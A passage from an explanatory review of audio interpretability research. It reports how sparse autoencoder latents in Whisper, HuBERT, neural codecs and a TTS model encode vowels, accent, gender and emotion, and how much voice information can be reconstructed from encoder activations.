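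Recognising a sound takes far fewer latents than erasing it. One or two were enough to recognise a spoken vowel, and 10 to 150 captured most of what a classifier needed to identify the speaker's gender or background noise. To erase the spoken letter "A" from HuBERT's latents, Aparin and colleagues had to delete 1,152 of them, or 19%. The other vowels remained recognisable until they had deleted over 27%. The paper's summary gives 19–27% as the share needed to erase a concept, but that range comes from these vowels. Erasing accent took about 2,000 latents, or a third of the total.

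These numbers also depend on the classifier. When it had a penalty on large weights, deleting 160 to 400 latents seemed to erase a vowel. Aparin and colleagues trust the classifier without the penalty more, since it can use any remaining traces of the vowel, but they had fewer training examples than latents, and its results were unstable.

Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues cut these false detections from 37% to 11% of non-speech clips by adjusting 100 latents, while the share of words Whisper got wrong in real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Adjusting the same latents three times as strongly almost eliminated false detections, but Whisper then got 98.4% of words wrong.

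Passing the activations through the SAE without adjusting anything raised the word error rate by only 0.1 points. The SAE therefore keeps the information Whisper uses for transcription, though not necessarily the voice.

### Accent, age and gender in codecs

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used linear classifiers to tell American from British speakers in four codecs. They gave the classifiers each codec's vector, averaged over the recording, and then an SAE's latents for that vector. They also tried giving them only which latents had fired, or only a sorted list of strengths. These are F1 scores averaged over the two accents, for one of the sparsest SAEs:

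| Codec | Codec's vector | Latents | Only which fired | Only strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 80.2% | 63.0% | 41.1% | 60.6% |
| DAC | 79.7% | 74.2% | 69.9% | 74.7% |
| Mimi | 88.8% | 82.4% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4% | 87.9% | 85.2% | 68.6% |

Accent was easiest to read from Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which were trained partly to imitate WavLM and HuBERT. For these two models, a list of which latents fired works almost as well as a list that also gives their strengths. For EnCodec, a classifier using only the list of which latents fired scored 41.1%, the same as if it had answered "American" every time. Leaving out the strengths can therefore lose information about accent, as it can about hue.

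In a second paper with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to estimate these traits from the codecs' output. In five codecs, plain reconstruction hardly changed the estimated gender or the contrast between American and British accents. Age estimates changed more. For speakers aged 18 to 30, the average estimate was 27.8 years from the original recordings and 36.7 after EnCodec reconstruction.

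Wang and colleagues then picked the 30 latents that fired relatively more often for each group, such as women or men, and adjusted them before decoding. Women's voices came out as male in all five codecs, and men's came out as female in three. In Mimi, adjusting random latents barely changed the estimated gender. Age and accent were harder to change, especially from young to old and from American to South Asian. Most changes also made the words harder to recognise and the sound worse, so the selected latents don't represent the trait alone. They chose the latents using the same recordings they tested them on, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new speakers.

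Emotion seems to be spread over several latents as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on IndexTTS2, a model that reads text aloud. They generated speech from 400 texts in seven emotions and 20 voices, and looked for latents that fired more often in emotional speech than in neutral speech with the same words and voice. Adjusting a small group of these latents could add or remove an emotion, and some affected a particular quality such as pitch. But IndexTTS2 has to represent emotion to produce emotional speech, so this is weaker evidence about incidental detail than a laughter latent in Whisper.

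### Turning activations back into sound

Even when a probe succeeds, researchers have to turn the activations back into sound to test whether the original voice can be heard again. *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion* (2017) describes a search for sound that matches a recogniser's activations. The speaker's gender was still audible in sound reconstructed from the last convolutional layers. The speaker's identity was lost in sound reconstructed from the fully connected layers after them, and the words were hard to make out. The recogniser identifies speech sounds from those fully connected layers, so they must still have retained the words in some form. The auditory metamers that Feather and colleagues made from late layers were similarly unintelligible.

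Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What does a network layer hear?*, trained a separate decoder for each of several layers in small speech recognisers. They then gave the decoded audio to a model that judges whether two recordings come from the same person. That model's error rate was 3.34% on original recordings, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Layer in the recogniser | Error rate |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 4.4% |
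| Fourth convolutional layer | 7.2% |
| First recurrent layer | 16.5% |
| Third recurrent layer | 30.0% |
| Fifth recurrent layer | 48.1% |

Listeners also found it harder to tell speakers apart in reconstructions from deeper layers. Background noise faded too, but this depended on training. In one example, piano music largely disappeared at the first recurrent layer of a recogniser trained on noisy speech, but it remained at that layer in a recogniser trained on clean speech. Training had a similar effect on the processing traces in image encoders.

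The last layer may still have contained the voice despite the 48.1% result. Li and colleagues trained their decoders to minimise the average error, so an uncertain voice comes out bland, like the grey fence. Each decoder also received only one moment of speech at a time. The voice is easier to recover from models trained without transcripts. *Neural Analysis and Synthesis* (2021) reports that a network could easily rebuild spectrograms from wav2vec features alone, so those features must contain information about pitch and speaker as well as words.

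Zhang and colleagues tried to rebuild speech from Whisper's last layer. The result scored 1.24 on PESQ, a speech quality scale on which an untouched recording gets about 4.5. Its speaker similarity was 0.81 out of 1, but all the recordings were of one woman, so the decoder could have learned her voice as part of its prior.

Without retraining the encoder, they then removed the non-linear step in its first two layers and its position codes, which are fixed numbers that mark each moment's place in the recording. Removing both raised PESQ to 3.67, and removing only the position codes raised it to 2.95. Adding a known code to a vector destroys no information, because anyone can subtract it again. Part of the ordinary encoder's poor result may therefore come from the reader failing to recover information that is still present, although the later layers also behave differently without the codes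 and may lose less information.

A harder test used speech from many people, and squeezed the last layer's activations down to 1,100 bits per second before decoding:

| Source of the speech | Words wrong | Speaker similarity | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 2.16% | 1.00 | 4.55 |
| Ordinary Whisper encoder | 5.95% | 0.78 | 1.95 |
| Encoder without the two components | 2.75% | 0.83 | 3.29 |

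The ordinary encoder's PESQ is about the same as EnCodec's in the same comparison (1.94 at 1,500 bits per second), even though the ordinary encoder was not trained to reconstruct audio. The decoder was not trained on the test speakers, so it can't simply have memorised their voices. None of these scores measures timing separately, but Whisper produces 50 vectors per second, in order, which gives a decoder the rough timing of the words.

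The best direct comparison of codecs with other encoders uses music. In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) trained decoders of the same design on activations from two sound classifiers (VGGish and ConvNeXt), a model that matches sounds with captions (CLAP), and a codec (EnCodec). They checked how often a reconstruction was closer to its own original than to any of 26,366 other clips.

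| Encoder | Numbers per five-second clip | Right clip found |
|---|---|---|
| VGGish | About 800 | 0.4% |
| CLAP, one vector | 512 | 0.6% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2,560 | 2.4% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies averaged | About 13,000 | 9.4% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept | About 89,000 | 35.2% |
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% |

Averaging loses detail in audio, as it does in images. But even without averaging over frequency, ConvNeXt does much worse than EnCodec with almost as many numbers, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference. ConvNeXt may have discarded more of the music, or stored it in a form that is harder to recover with this decoder. The decoder did have limits, because EnCodec's own decoder identified the right clip every time.

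Glytsos and McFee removed the singing from their music, so the comparison leaves out the human voice. The evidence for speech is more limited than for images. The layer-by-layer scores come from 2019 recognisers that got more than a fifth of words wrong, and Zhang and colleagues rebuilt sound only from Whisper's last layer. Training a separate decoder on each of Whisper's layers and testing each decoder on new speakers would show much more clearly where a voice becomes hard to recover.
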